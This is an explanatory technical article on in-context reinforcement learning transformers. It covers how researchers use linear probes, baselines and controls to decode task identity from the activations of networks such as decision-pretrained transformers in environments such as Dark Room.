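# Decoding task identity from in-context reinforcement learning transformers

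## What are in-context reinforcement learning transformers, and what is task identity?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's decision rule, called its policy, is usually a neural network, and learning usually means changing the network's weights. After training, in-context reinforcement learning transformers improve at an unfamiliar task while their weights stay fixed. They do this because their input includes a growing record, called the context, of the states, actions and rewards they have encountered in that task. The term "in-context reinforcement learning" dates from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), though *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the behaviour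 back to work from 2016.

If such a policy gets better at a task that nobody has described to it, something in its computation must depend on which task it faces. Experiments are needed to determine whether an observer can read that information from the network's internal activations, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines a task and distinguishes one task from another.

### Tasks and families of tasks

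A reinforcement learning task has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(x′ | x, a) that gives the probability of each next state x′ after action a in state x, and a reward rule R(r | x, a, x′). Together with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, these form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

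Dark Room is a small environment often used in this literature. In Laskin and colleagues' version, the agent stands on a 9 × 9 grid, observes its own coordinates, and can step in four directions or stay put. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches an unmarked goal square and 0 otherwise. Each episode starts at the centre and lasts 20 steps.

Each possible goal square defines a different MDP. Together these MDPs form a family of tasks, with each task w drawn from a distribution p(w). The tasks in a family usually share their states and actions and differ in reward, dynamics, or both. As an example of varying dynamics, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a racing game in which the track may be more or less slippery. They separate what an agent can learn about the whole family, such as how to steer and how to process the image on the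 screen, from identifying the particular MDP it is in now. Training can put knowledge about the family into the weights, but the current MDP changes from one deployment to the next, so a policy with fixed weights has to identify it from the context C. Such a policy has the form π(a | x, C). Moeini and colleagues contrast this with goal-conditioned agents, which receive the task as an explicit input.

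### From context to action

A transformer takes as input a sequence of vectors called tokens. Here each token usually represents one step of interaction, rather than a piece of text as in a language model. One common layout stacks a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state into a single vector. Another combines the previous action and reward with the current state.

A learned linear map turns each token into an embedding, a vector of the network's working width that starts the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small language models, describes the residual stream as a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. Information that one layer writes stays available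 to later layers unless one of them removes it.

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, small feedforward networks that process each token separately. An attention head computes three vectors from every token, a query q, a key k and a value v, each of dimension D. For token i, it scores every token j by the inner product of q_i and k_j, divides by √D, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then applies a linear map to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to token i's residual stream. In a causal transformer, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In Dark Room, the token for the current state could use attention to collect the coordinates from the step when a reward arrived. After the last layer, a linear readout at one position gives a probability for each action.

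The position where the action comes out depends on the token layout, and anyone who wants to look inside the network needs to know it. When the tokens follow the order of events, the action comes out at the newest token. The decision-pretrained transformer, described below, has a separate query token for the current state, and its original design puts that token before the context tokens. Because the network is causal, the residual stream at the query token contains no information about the context. The prediction that uses the first j transitions comes out at the j-th context token.

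A recurrent policy carries a single fixed-size vector instead of a list of past steps, and updates that vector after each step. Any task information the policy needs later has to be in the vector.

### AD, DPT and AdA

Laskin and colleagues developed algorithm distillation (AD). They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source algorithm, on many separate tasks and save each run's whole learning history, including the early episodes with poor performance. They then train a transformer to predict the source algorithm's next action from the preceding history. The context has to span several episodes to show the source algorithm improving. To predict accurately, the transformer must then infer how well the source policy was doing and what a slightly better policy would do next.

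Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the prediction target to the optimal action. To train their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), they draw a task, a dataset of transitions from that task and, independently, a query state. The transformer must predict the task's optimal action for the query state, given that state and the dataset. The transitions can come from random behaviour, an expert or another algorithm. The model never receives the task itself, but labelling the optimal actions requires a good policy for every training task.

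AdA, the Adaptive Agent that DeepMind presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learns from its own experience by reinforcement learning, with some early guidance from a smaller teacher network. It sees first-person pixels of XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The network uses its history to predict action probabilities, future rewards, and values, which are the total rewards it can expect. Each episode consists of several trials of the same task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, so a discovery in the first trial can help in the third.

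### The task belief

An agent in the centre of the Dark Room should go up or left if the goal is in the top left corner, and down or right if it is in the bottom right corner. A rule based only on the agent's coordinates cannot be right in both cases. An MDP's state is supposed to contain everything relevant to the next decision, so when the task is unknown, the coordinates alone are not a complete state.

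Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, make this precise by treating the pair (x, w) as the true state. The environment draws w at the start and holds it fixed, and the agent observes only x. A process whose state the agent sees only in part is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and in general the best policy for a POMDP depends on the entire history of observations, actions and rewards. Here the history matters because of what it reveals about w. The task belief is the posterior distribution

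b_t(w) = p(w | history up to time t).

To compute it, start from p(w) and multiply in, for each step, the probability that task w gives to the observed transition and reward. When the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and lands in x′, the old belief b becomes the new belief b′:

b′(w) = R_w(r | x, a, x′) · P_w(x′ | x, a) · b(w) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all tasks. If every Dark Room square is equally likely to hold the goal, each starts with probability 1/81. An agent that has stood on 21 different squares without reward has ruled those out and gives 1/60 to each of the rest. One reward settles the matter. On a slippery track with noisy dynamics the belief would narrow more gradually, since each skid is somewhat more probable under some values of slipperiness than under others.

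Humplik and colleagues argue that if only the task's identity is hidden, the current state and the task belief are enough to act optimally. The agent chooses its actions from the history without access to w, so the probability of those actions given the history is the same under every task and cancels out of the belief. Given a history, the belief therefore doesn't depend on the policy that produced it. The update rule also shows that the next belief can be computed from the current belief and the latest step alone.

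The same holds for prediction. The probability of reaching x′ is the average of P_w(x′ | x, a) over tasks, weighted by b(w), and the expected reward is averaged the same way. So the pair (x, b) has transition and reward rules that don't depend on earlier history, which makes it the state of a new, fully observed MDP. An MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the history can affect the optimal action only through x and b. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for the task, meaning that it retains all the information about w in the context.

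This result is about optimal agents, and Humplik and colleagues note that in many tasks an agent can act optimally without the full belief. For example, on the last pull of a slot machine with several arms, an agent only needs to know which arm has the highest expected payout. Computing the exact belief is also intractable in all but the simplest cases, so a trained network will at best approximate it.

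The condition about hidden information also matters. In the Numpad environment, a robot must touch floor tiles in a secret order, and the reward depends on which partial sequences it has already completed. Even an agent that knew the secret order would need to remember its progress. First-person environments such as XLand pose the same difficulty, because much of the world and parts of the task are hidden from the agent's view.

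A belief about the task also does not determine behaviour by itself. Humplik and colleagues compared two agents searching for a rewarded point on a semicircle. One was trained to make the best use of its belief. In each episode it swept along as much of the arc as it could, skipping the stretches it had already covered. The other used a form of posterior sampling, which draws one task from the belief and acts as if it were the true one. This agent guessed a single target per episode, went there, and guessed again after a miss. It adapted much more slowly than the first.

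### What can distinguish one task from another

Task identity is whatever separates one member of a family from the others, and it takes quite different forms.

| Form of identity | Environment | What differs between tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete label | Miniworld (Lee and colleagues) | Colour of the target box | 4 colours |
| Goal location | Dark Room (Laskin and colleagues) | Rewarded square | 81 |
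| Pair of locations | Dark Key-to-Door (Laskin and colleagues) | Squares of an invisible key and door | 6,561 |
| Continuous location | Watermaze (Laskin and colleagues) | Position of a hidden platform | Infinite |
| Continuous reward parameter | Cheetah (Humplik and colleagues) | Target running speed, from 3 to 10 | Infinite |
| Continuous dynamics parameter | Racing game (Hoppmann and Scholz) | Slipperiness of the track | Infinite |
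| Sequence | Numpad (Humplik and colleagues) | Order of up to four neighbouring tiles | 704 |
| Composed set of rules | XLand 2.0 (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*) | Goal, world layout and production rules | More than 10⁴⁰ |

The last row involves the production rules of XLand 2.0. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects that replace the ones in the condition when it holds. One game can have several rules. The designers can hide a whole rule, hide one object wherever it appears in the rules, or hide only the relation that the objects must satisfy. AdA receives the goal and any visible rules as input, so it has to infer only the hidden parts, and no single label would sensibly describe such a task.

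Even a small family of tasks can be described in more than one way. The 704 Numpad tasks could be numbered from 1 to 704, but the numbers would not show that two sequences share their first three tiles. Humplik and colleagues trained a separate network to infer the task from the agent's history, using various targets. The agent did best when the target was the tile sequence, which they suggest is easier to learn because of its structure. The task index, a learned embedding of the task and an expert's actions also helped, but less.

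Some information about a task is too detailed for a label. For example, in the gridworld agents of *From Memories to Maps* (2025), the internal representations of states come to mirror the grid's layout as the context grows.

### Acting on the task without a label for it

Run and Ding (2026) say in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a policy can behave as if it knew the task without explicitly representing a belief about it, as long as some computation in the policy has the same effect on its actions. DPT shows how this might happen. It is trained to predict an optimal action, so it learns a distribution over actions, and Lee and colleagues point out that this bypasses the usual step of computing a distribution over tasks.

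In Dark Room, a transformer that has already found the goal could attend to the rewarded step, copy the goal's coordinates, compare them with its current position and output a direction. The coordinates would pass through the residual stream, but the network would not need a unit for "task 37". Before the first reward, it could check the surrounding squares against the context at each step and move toward one it has not visited, without computing the set of goals that remain possible. A recurrent policy cannot look back at earlier steps, so it would have to keep some summary of the visited squares in its hidden state.

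Moeini and colleagues discuss the opposite hypothesis, that earlier in-context agents worked by finding the training tasks most similar to the current one and acting as if they were in one of those. A network that did this would contain something close to a label. Newer agents often cope better with tasks unlike their training tasks, which suggests they use a more general procedure, but Moeini and colleagues consider the reason for the improvement an open problem.

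Behaviour only partly distinguishes these cases. Run and Ding propose pairing the same observation with different valid contexts and checking whether the policy's actions change in the direction the contexts imply. A policy that passes is using its context, but it might represent a goal coordinate, a full belief over tasks, or only a preference for the next move. Two Dark Room goals in the same direction from the agent require the same next step, so the action at that square cannot distinguish them, but the activations might.

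## How is task identity decoded from a transformer?

Two Dark Room goals may produce different activations in a network even when they call for the same next step. Experimenters look for such differences with a probe, a small, usually linear model trained to predict the task from a frozen policy's activations. If the probe succeeds on new tasks, the activations contain task information in a form the probe can read. Fitting a probe is ordinary supervised learning, and most of the difficulty is in ruling out other reasons for a good score.

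### The procedure

An experimenter starts by choosing what the probe should predict. Many studies use a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, which has 100 possible goals. The target could be a label from 1 to 100, the goal's two coordinates, the angle from the agent to the goal, or the full task belief, a list of 100 probabilities. A label does not show which goals are close together, just as numbering Numpad sequences does not show which ones are similar. Coordinates preserve these distances, so a probe can apply what it learns from some goals to others. On a slippery track, the natural target is the slipperiness.

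Labels, coordinates and parameters describe the true task, which the policy may not have had a chance to discover yet. The belief is therefore a fairer target early in a context. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a posterior of this kind to probe language models.

It also helps to choose in advance an alternative quantity that the network might encode instead of task identity. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a network reads a sequence from one of several Markov chains and predicts the next state. It could do this by identifying the chain or by keeping statistics on which states follow which. The researchers fitted linear decoders to the same internal vector for both quantities and found significant encoding only of the chain's identity.

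After choosing a target, the experimenter runs the frozen policy on many tasks and stores the residual stream vector h at each layer and token. The experimenter then trains a separate probe for each combination of layer, token type and context length, because information can be present in one place and absent in another. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) probes this way in 12-layer transformers trained on regression problems. In these problems, the same fixed function transforms every input, and a linear rule that is new in each context then produces the answer. Linear probes recovered the function's output best in the lower layers, while the error in recovering the ideal prediction fell steadily from the first layer to the last. In one network, the function's output appeared at the input tokens in layer 5 and at the answer tokens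 in layer 6, and the prediction formed from layer 7 onward.

Probing only the last layer would have missed most of that sequence, and it can also understate what a network encodes. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes could read an agent's hidden subgoals from deep in a six-layer gridworld transformer, but probes near the output layer got worse once the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

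Causal attention makes it easy to vary the context length, since one pass over a long context also gives the activations for every prefix of it. If a query token follows the context, the experimenter presents that token after each prefix of interest.

For a continuous target y, such as a coordinate or a running speed, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = Wh + c, and chooses W and c to minimise

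Σₙ ‖yₙ − Whₙ − c‖² + λ‖W‖²

over the training examples n. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, which matters when h has hundreds of dimensions and there are only a few hundred tasks. Experimenters usually set λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data, scoring on the rest, and rotating the parts. They then report the score on the test tasks,

R² = 1 − Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² / Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)²,

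where ȳ is the mean of the target. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that does no better than always predicting the mean has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

To decode an angle θ, the experimenter fits one ridge regression for sin θ and another for cos θ, then recovers the angle as θ̂ = atan2(predicted sin θ, predicted cos θ). The experimenter doesn't regress on θ directly because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

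For discrete tasks, logistic regression gives each task w a weight vector a_w and an offset c_w, and assigns it the probability

q(w | h) = exp(a_w · h + c_w) / Σᵥ exp(a_v · h + c_v).

Training minimises the average of −log q(wₙ | hₙ), where wₙ is the true task, usually plus a penalty on the weights. Accuracy is the share of test contexts in which the true task gets the highest probability. When some tasks are more common than others, balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each task so that the common ones don't dominate the score. *From Memories to Maps* uses this approach to decode continuous variables, angles and classes.

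The same logistic probe can be trained to match the full belief bₙ by minimising −Σ_w bₙ(w) log q(w | hₙ). Given the context, the true task is a random draw from the belief, so this loss has the same average and the same ideal solution as the loss on labels, without the noise of the draw. The average loss is the entropy of the belief plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the belief, which is zero only when the two match. The entropy measures how uncertain the task remains given the context, and no probe can have an average loss below it.

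The experimenter tests the probe on tasks that were not used to fit it, which is a problem if the probe predicts task labels. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 of the 100 Dark Room goals and kept 20 for testing. A logistic probe fitted on those 80 goals has no output for the other 20, so it would score zero on them. A ridge probe that predicts coordinates can place a goal on a square that was not a goal in the fitting data. The experimenter can still test a label probe on new contexts from the goals used to fit it, but success then only shows that the probe can identify known tasks.

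The last step is to plot test accuracy against context length. Accuracy should rise as the context reveals more about the task, and each point needs to be compared with how well the task could be identified from a context of that length.

### The decoding ceiling in Dark Room

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on any of the 100 squares, and the agent's path does not depend on the goal's location. The second condition holds for all 100,000 of Lee and colleagues' contexts, because they collected them with a uniformly random policy. How well could the best possible decoder do after the agent has visited k distinct squares?

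With probability k/100, the goal is among the visited squares. The context then contains a reward, and the decoder can name the goal for certain. With probability (100 − k)/100, the context contains no reward. The belief is then uniform over the remaining 100 − k squares, and the best guess is right with probability 1/(100 − k). Averaged over goals, the decoding ceiling is

k/100 × 1 + (100 − k)/100 × 1/(100 − k) = (k + 1)/100.

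The ceiling is 1% at the start, 51% at k = 50 and 100% at k = 99, when only one square is left. Random walks of the same length visit different numbers of squares, but the formula is linear in k, so putting the average k into it gives the average ceiling.

Suppose a probe scores 45% at k = 50. Half of the contexts contain a reward, and in the other half no decoder can average more than 2%, so no decoder could beat 51% overall. The probe therefore reaches 88% of the maximum possible score, and it must be right in 88% to 90% of the contexts with a reward. Its low score doesn't mean that the network has lost track of the task more than half the time. In the other 10% to 12% of contexts with a reward, the network may have discarded the goal's location or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe may also have had too little training data.

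A score of 60% at k = 50 would mean that information about the goal had reached the probe by some route that the calculation leaves out.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a network tracks the squares it has ruled out. Suppose a network stores the location of a rewarded square but keeps no record of the empty ones. At k = 50, a decoder reading it would be right in every context with a reward and would guess among all 100 squares in the others, for an overall accuracy of 50.5%. Tracking the 50 eliminated squares would raise this only to 51%. The logarithmic loss is more sensitive. At k = 50, it averages ½ log₂ 50, or about 2.8 bits, with the exact belief and ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits, without the eliminations. Using this loss to score the contexts without a reward separately would test whether a network represents a belief before the first reward.

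Coordinate probes also have a maximum possible R². Without a reward, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average position of the unvisited squares. If those squares are spread evenly across the room, the maximum at k = 50 is about 0.5.

### Controls

An untrained transformer still passes information along, because attention with random weights mixes earlier tokens into later ones. The experimenter therefore repeats the whole procedure on the same architecture at its initial weights, and can attribute only the difference between the two scores to training.

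A probe can sometimes read the task directly from the input, without the network remembering anything. When the agent in Dark Room is standing on the goal, for example, the coordinates in the last token are the goal's coordinates. A baseline probe on the last few input tokens detects this, and one on the whole raw context shows how much the probe can work out by itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a similar baseline for an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. For each square, they tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's internal state did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving the probes the surrounding 3 × 3 patch helped the raw-board baseline a lot but the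 internal-state probes very little, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reports similar comparisons for language-model agents, with surface text and metadata as the baselines.

A linear baseline on the raw context can be too easy to beat. In a raw Dark Room context, the goal is the position at the step where the reward is 1. Extracting it means multiplying positions by rewards, which a linear probe cannot do, so the baseline will do badly even though the context contains the goal. A small nonlinear baseline gives a better idea of how much the transformer's computation contributes.

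Experimenters can check the pipeline for errors by shuffling the task labels across episodes and retraining the probe. The labels are now unrelated to the tasks, so the test score should fall to chance, and a higher score points to a leak between the training and test data. All time steps in an episode should share the same shuffled label. If each step gets its own random label, a probe that merely recognises episodes will also fall to chance, and the leak will go undetected.

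The most common leak comes from splitting the data by time step. The contexts at steps 57 and 58 of an episode share 57 steps. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the probe can predict the label by memorising the episode. Splitting by task prevents this. *PR-OPD* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a related rule for its probes, keeping each trajectory within a single cross-validation fold.

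The probe's own capacity is another concern. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation preserves all of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure this, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 they used for parts of speech. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels, but only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

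Hewitt and Liang ran this test on the language model ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but it could memorise far more of the random labels, scoring 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

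A Dark Room version of this control would give each square a fixed random goal label and train the probe to predict the label of the agent's current square. The probe could succeed only by reading the agent's position and memorising a table. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. It does not prove that the real information is absent. Bush and colleagues limited the problem by using linear probes with only 160 or 1,440 parameters.

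### Actions that reveal the task

The formula for the task belief leaves out the probability of the agent's actions, because the agent chose them without access to the task. Many datasets for in-context reinforcement learning break this condition. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), one of the policies that collect Dark Room data is an expert that stays still once it receives a reward. Someone could delete every reward from its record and still find the goal, because the agent stopped there.

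Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, collected their Dark Room data by training an agent separately on each goal with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a complete learning history, the agent's actions reveal nothing about the goal beyond what the earlier steps already show. But in a window cut from late in training, the agent may head straight for its goal because it learned from rewards that came before the window, so its first few steps can reveal the goal before any reward appears.

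If the collecting policy μ_w depends on the task, the belief needs an extra factor for each step:

b(w) ∝ p(w) · Πₜ μ_w(aₜ | xₜ) · P_w(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ) · R_w(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The decoding ceiling rises as well, and (k + 1)/100 no longer applies.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, state the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable tells about another. Following earlier work, they divide the context into the states and actions, X_b, and the rewards and next states, X_t. For a representation Z and a task M,

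I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b).

I(Z; X_t | X_b) measures how much the representation Z retains about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. I(Z; X_b) measures how much it retains about where the agent went and what it did. A probe for the task M measures something close to I(Z; M), so a good score may be due in large part to the behaviour of the policy that collected the data.

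The policy that collects the contexts can greatly affect how well a task is inferred. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) used policies trained on arbitrary tasks to collect contexts for each test task, then measured how well agents performed with them. Performance generally fell. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, where the tasks are target running speeds, two earlier methods almost completely failed to infer the task, while a method trained on the true task labels continued to perform well. Experimenters can test a probe in the same way, by fitting it on ordinary contexts and testing it on contexts from mismatched policies. Using one random policy for every task, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

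The policy's next action can also leak the task, even when the context is neutral, because activations near the output have to encode that action, which depends on the goal. In Dark Room this leak is small. If the query state is independent of the goal, a decoder that sees only which of the five actions the policy picks can name at most five different goals, so it can be right at most 5% of the time. The action reveals much more in a small task family, such as Lee and colleagues' four box colours. The policy's action probabilities can also carry more information than the action it picks, so a probe on them is a useful baseline. *PR-OPD* includes several such baselines, which use the probability of the chosen token, the 64 most likely tokens, or a compressed version of the whole output distribution. Another check is to compare only goals that call for the same action.

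### Elapsed time and the XLand-MiniGrid audit

The policy's knowledge of the task and the elapsed time both increase as the context grows. A vector that encodes only elapsed time would therefore correlate with anything that changes steadily over an episode. If episodes end on success, their length also depends on the task, because distant goals take longer to reach. Training a separate probe at each context length removes this confound, since elapsed time is then the same for every example.

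Studies that pool different lengths need another control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which would leave such a probe's score unchanged. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

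Elapsed time can also mislead researchers about behaviour, if they take an agent's better performance as evidence that it remembers what it has seen. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) audited such a case in *Memory or a Clock?*, using XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with objects and rules. On a 7 × 7 grid, an agent had 32 steps to pick up a red ball and could see only a 5 × 5 patch in front of it. Success at step t earned a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32. The audit compared an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with an MLP that had no memory. Over 30 training seeds, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%, with the LSTM ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

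Memory seems a likely explanation because the ball is often out of view, but the LSTM was also 3.9 times larger than the MLP and could count steps. To separate the effects of these differences, Reveron-Fonseca trained more agents, with 10 or 20 seeds each, and tested them on 64 new maps.

| Agent | Parameters | Receives the time step | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | No | 95.0% |
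| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 11,367 | No | 67.0% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 11,495 | Yes | 91.5% |
| Large MLP | 11,401 | No | 65.1% |
| Large MLP | 11,399 | Yes | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | 2,919 | No | 61.9% |
| Small MLP | 2,951 | Yes | 90.7% |
| MLP that sees the last four observations | 11,381 | Yes | 74.2% |

The plan, written before these runs, required the LSTM to beat the large MLP with the time step by at least 15 percentage points. The actual margin was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. On the seeds common to all agents, the LSTM led the small MLP by 34 points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of that gap to size, 78% to access to the time step and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does.

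The reward shrinks with every step and the episode stops at step 32, so the same view is worth more early in an episode than late. A network that cannot distinguish the two cases has to average their values, which makes its learning signal worse.

Reveron-Fonseca also trained a ridge probe to predict the time step from the LSTM's output, keeping each map within one fold. The probe's R² was 0.84 with the trained LSTM and 0.52 with the LSTM at its initial weights. A recurrent state drifts as inputs accumulate, even without training, so training accounts for only part of the 0.84. The R² was 0.04 when the LSTM's state was erased at every step, −0.19 when the probe used the raw observation, and −0.10 with shuffled labels.

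The audit covers one fixed task, one learning algorithm and very small networks, so it does not measure how much knowing the time step contributes to in-context reinforcement learning. Reveron-Fonseca also added three of the agents after seeing earlier results: the large MLP without the time step, and the small MLP and erased LSTM with the time step. Still, the effect is large, and a transformer whose context grows at every step can often infer the time step too. Researchers should therefore test a memory-free baseline that receives the step count before they attribute such a policy's success to memory of the task.

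### Decodability and use

A probe that passes every control shows that task information is present, but the policy may not use it. Information can stay in the residual stream because no later layer removes it, and a probe can find a direction that no attention head or MLP layer reads. To test whether the policy uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene on the model and observe its behaviour. For example, if the policy in Dark Room uses the decoded goal, editing the activations to move that goal to another corner should make the agent walk there. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent by editing the plans they had decoded from it. Guo and colleagues used a small trainable embedding to feed new linear problems directly into the upper layers of a trained transformer, and found that those layers solved them almost optimally. Reveron-Fonseca gave the time step to the LSTM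 with the erased state, which restored 24 of the 28 points lost through the erasure. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the policy may use task information in a form that a linear readout misses.

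## What has been decoded from decision-pretrained transformers?

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is trained only to predict a good action, not to identify the task, so its activations come to encode task information only to the extent that it helps with that prediction. The training procedure therefore affects what a probe is likely to find, and at which token.

### Training a DPT

Lee and colleagues build each training example from a query state s_q, n transitions from the same task w, and a label a*, which is an optimal action for w at s_q.

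Each transition becomes one token. The query token has the same length, with zeros in place of the action, next state and reward. The network is a GPT-2-style causal transformer, but Lee and colleagues leave out positional encodings, which usually mark each token's place in the sequence, because the order of the transitions often doesn't matter.

The network makes a prediction after every transition. If Dⱼ is the first j transitions and M(a | s_q, Dⱼ) is the probability that the network gives to action a, the loss for one example is

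−Σⱼ log M(a* | s_q, Dⱼ),

with j running from 1 to n. A single example therefore trains the network on contexts of every length up to n. The network also gives an output for an empty context, which *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) interprets as the model's prior in its study of bandits, one-step tasks in which an agent chooses among several arms.

The label depends on the task, and the context usually leaves several tasks possible. If the agent that collected the context did not know the task, the loss is lowest when the network averages the optimal policies π*_w, weighted by the task belief bⱼ:

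M(a | s_q, Dⱼ) = Σ_w bⱼ(w) π*_w(a | s_q).

In a Dark Room with 100 equally likely goals and an empty context, staying put is optimal only if the query square is the goal, so the ideal network gives that action a probability of 1%. Once the context contains a reward, only one goal is possible, and the ideal network outputs an optimal action for that goal.

This output requires much less information than the goal. Naming one of 100 goals takes about 6.6 bits, while naming one of five actions takes at most 2.3. Because Lee and colleagues put the query token first, every context token can attend to it, and the network can compute only what matters for that query. If the query token comes last in a causal network, the context tokens cannot depend on it, so any processing at those tokens has to be useful for whichever state is queried. Two DPTs with the same objective could therefore hold different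 information at their context tokens because of token order alone.

Lee and colleagues' evidence that the network extracts task information is behavioural. Their Dark Room model has four layers and a width of 32. It earned an average return of 61.5 on the 20 held-out goals, using contexts from a random policy that had earned an average of 1.1. Whenever the context contained a transition to the goal, the agent walked straight there. The network must therefore have carried the goal's location from a context token to the output in some form.

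Another of their experiments suggests that a DPT does more than recognise which training task it is in. They designed a Dark Room with three possible tasks and pretrained a network on expert demonstrations of two of them. At test time they gave it the third task, with demonstrations of the first two as context, and it found a path to the new goal by combining parts of both. A network that only matched the context to a known task would have gone to one of the old goals, although this is a small demonstration with only three tasks.

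Optimal labels are less necessary in practice than the description suggests. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate PPO agent on each of the 80 training goals and used those agents to generate both the contexts and the labels, the resulting DPT performed about as well as the original.

### Networks that have to build their own map

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan examined the activations of DPTs trained on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. Their networks have three layers and a width of 512. One family of tasks is set in a 5 × 5 gridworld and the other in seven-layer tree mazes that branch from a root. The reward's location varies between tasks, and the network has to infer it from its context.

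In Lee and colleagues' Dark Room, a state token contains the agent's coordinates, so a probe that recovers the agent's position may only be reading the input. Fang and Rajan removed this shortcut by giving every state a new random encoding in every task, so the vector for the top left corner in one task may not represent any state in the next.

Task identity in this setting has two parts, the assignment of encodings to places and the location of the reward. The context contains enough information to infer both. If the action "right" moves the agent from encoding u to encoding v, then v is one step to the right of u. A few dozen such transitions could determine the relative positions of all 25 states, and attempts to walk through the outer wall would show where the grid ends. A single encoding contains none of this information.

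Fang and Rajan could decode the direction of the goal from the query token. A query state's encoding alone does not indicate where the reward is, so the query token must come after the context in these networks. Any processing at the context tokens therefore cannot depend on which state the network will have to act in.

Fang and Rajan first asked whether the network's representations of states come to resemble the true layout, using a measure called kernel alignment. For a set of states, one matrix K contains the similarity between the activation vectors of every pair of states. A second matrix L contains the similarity of the same pairs on the true map, where nearby states are more alike. In its basic form, the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices,

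A = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²),

which equals 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

The alignment with the true map rose as the context grew, which is more informative than the level of alignment at any one length. In the main experiments, nearby states have correlated encodings, so even the raw inputs somewhat resemble the map. But the encodings and the weights are the same at every context length, so they cannot explain the rise. Fang and Rajan's further checks include uncorrelated encodings, which contain no information about the map, and a six-layer network.

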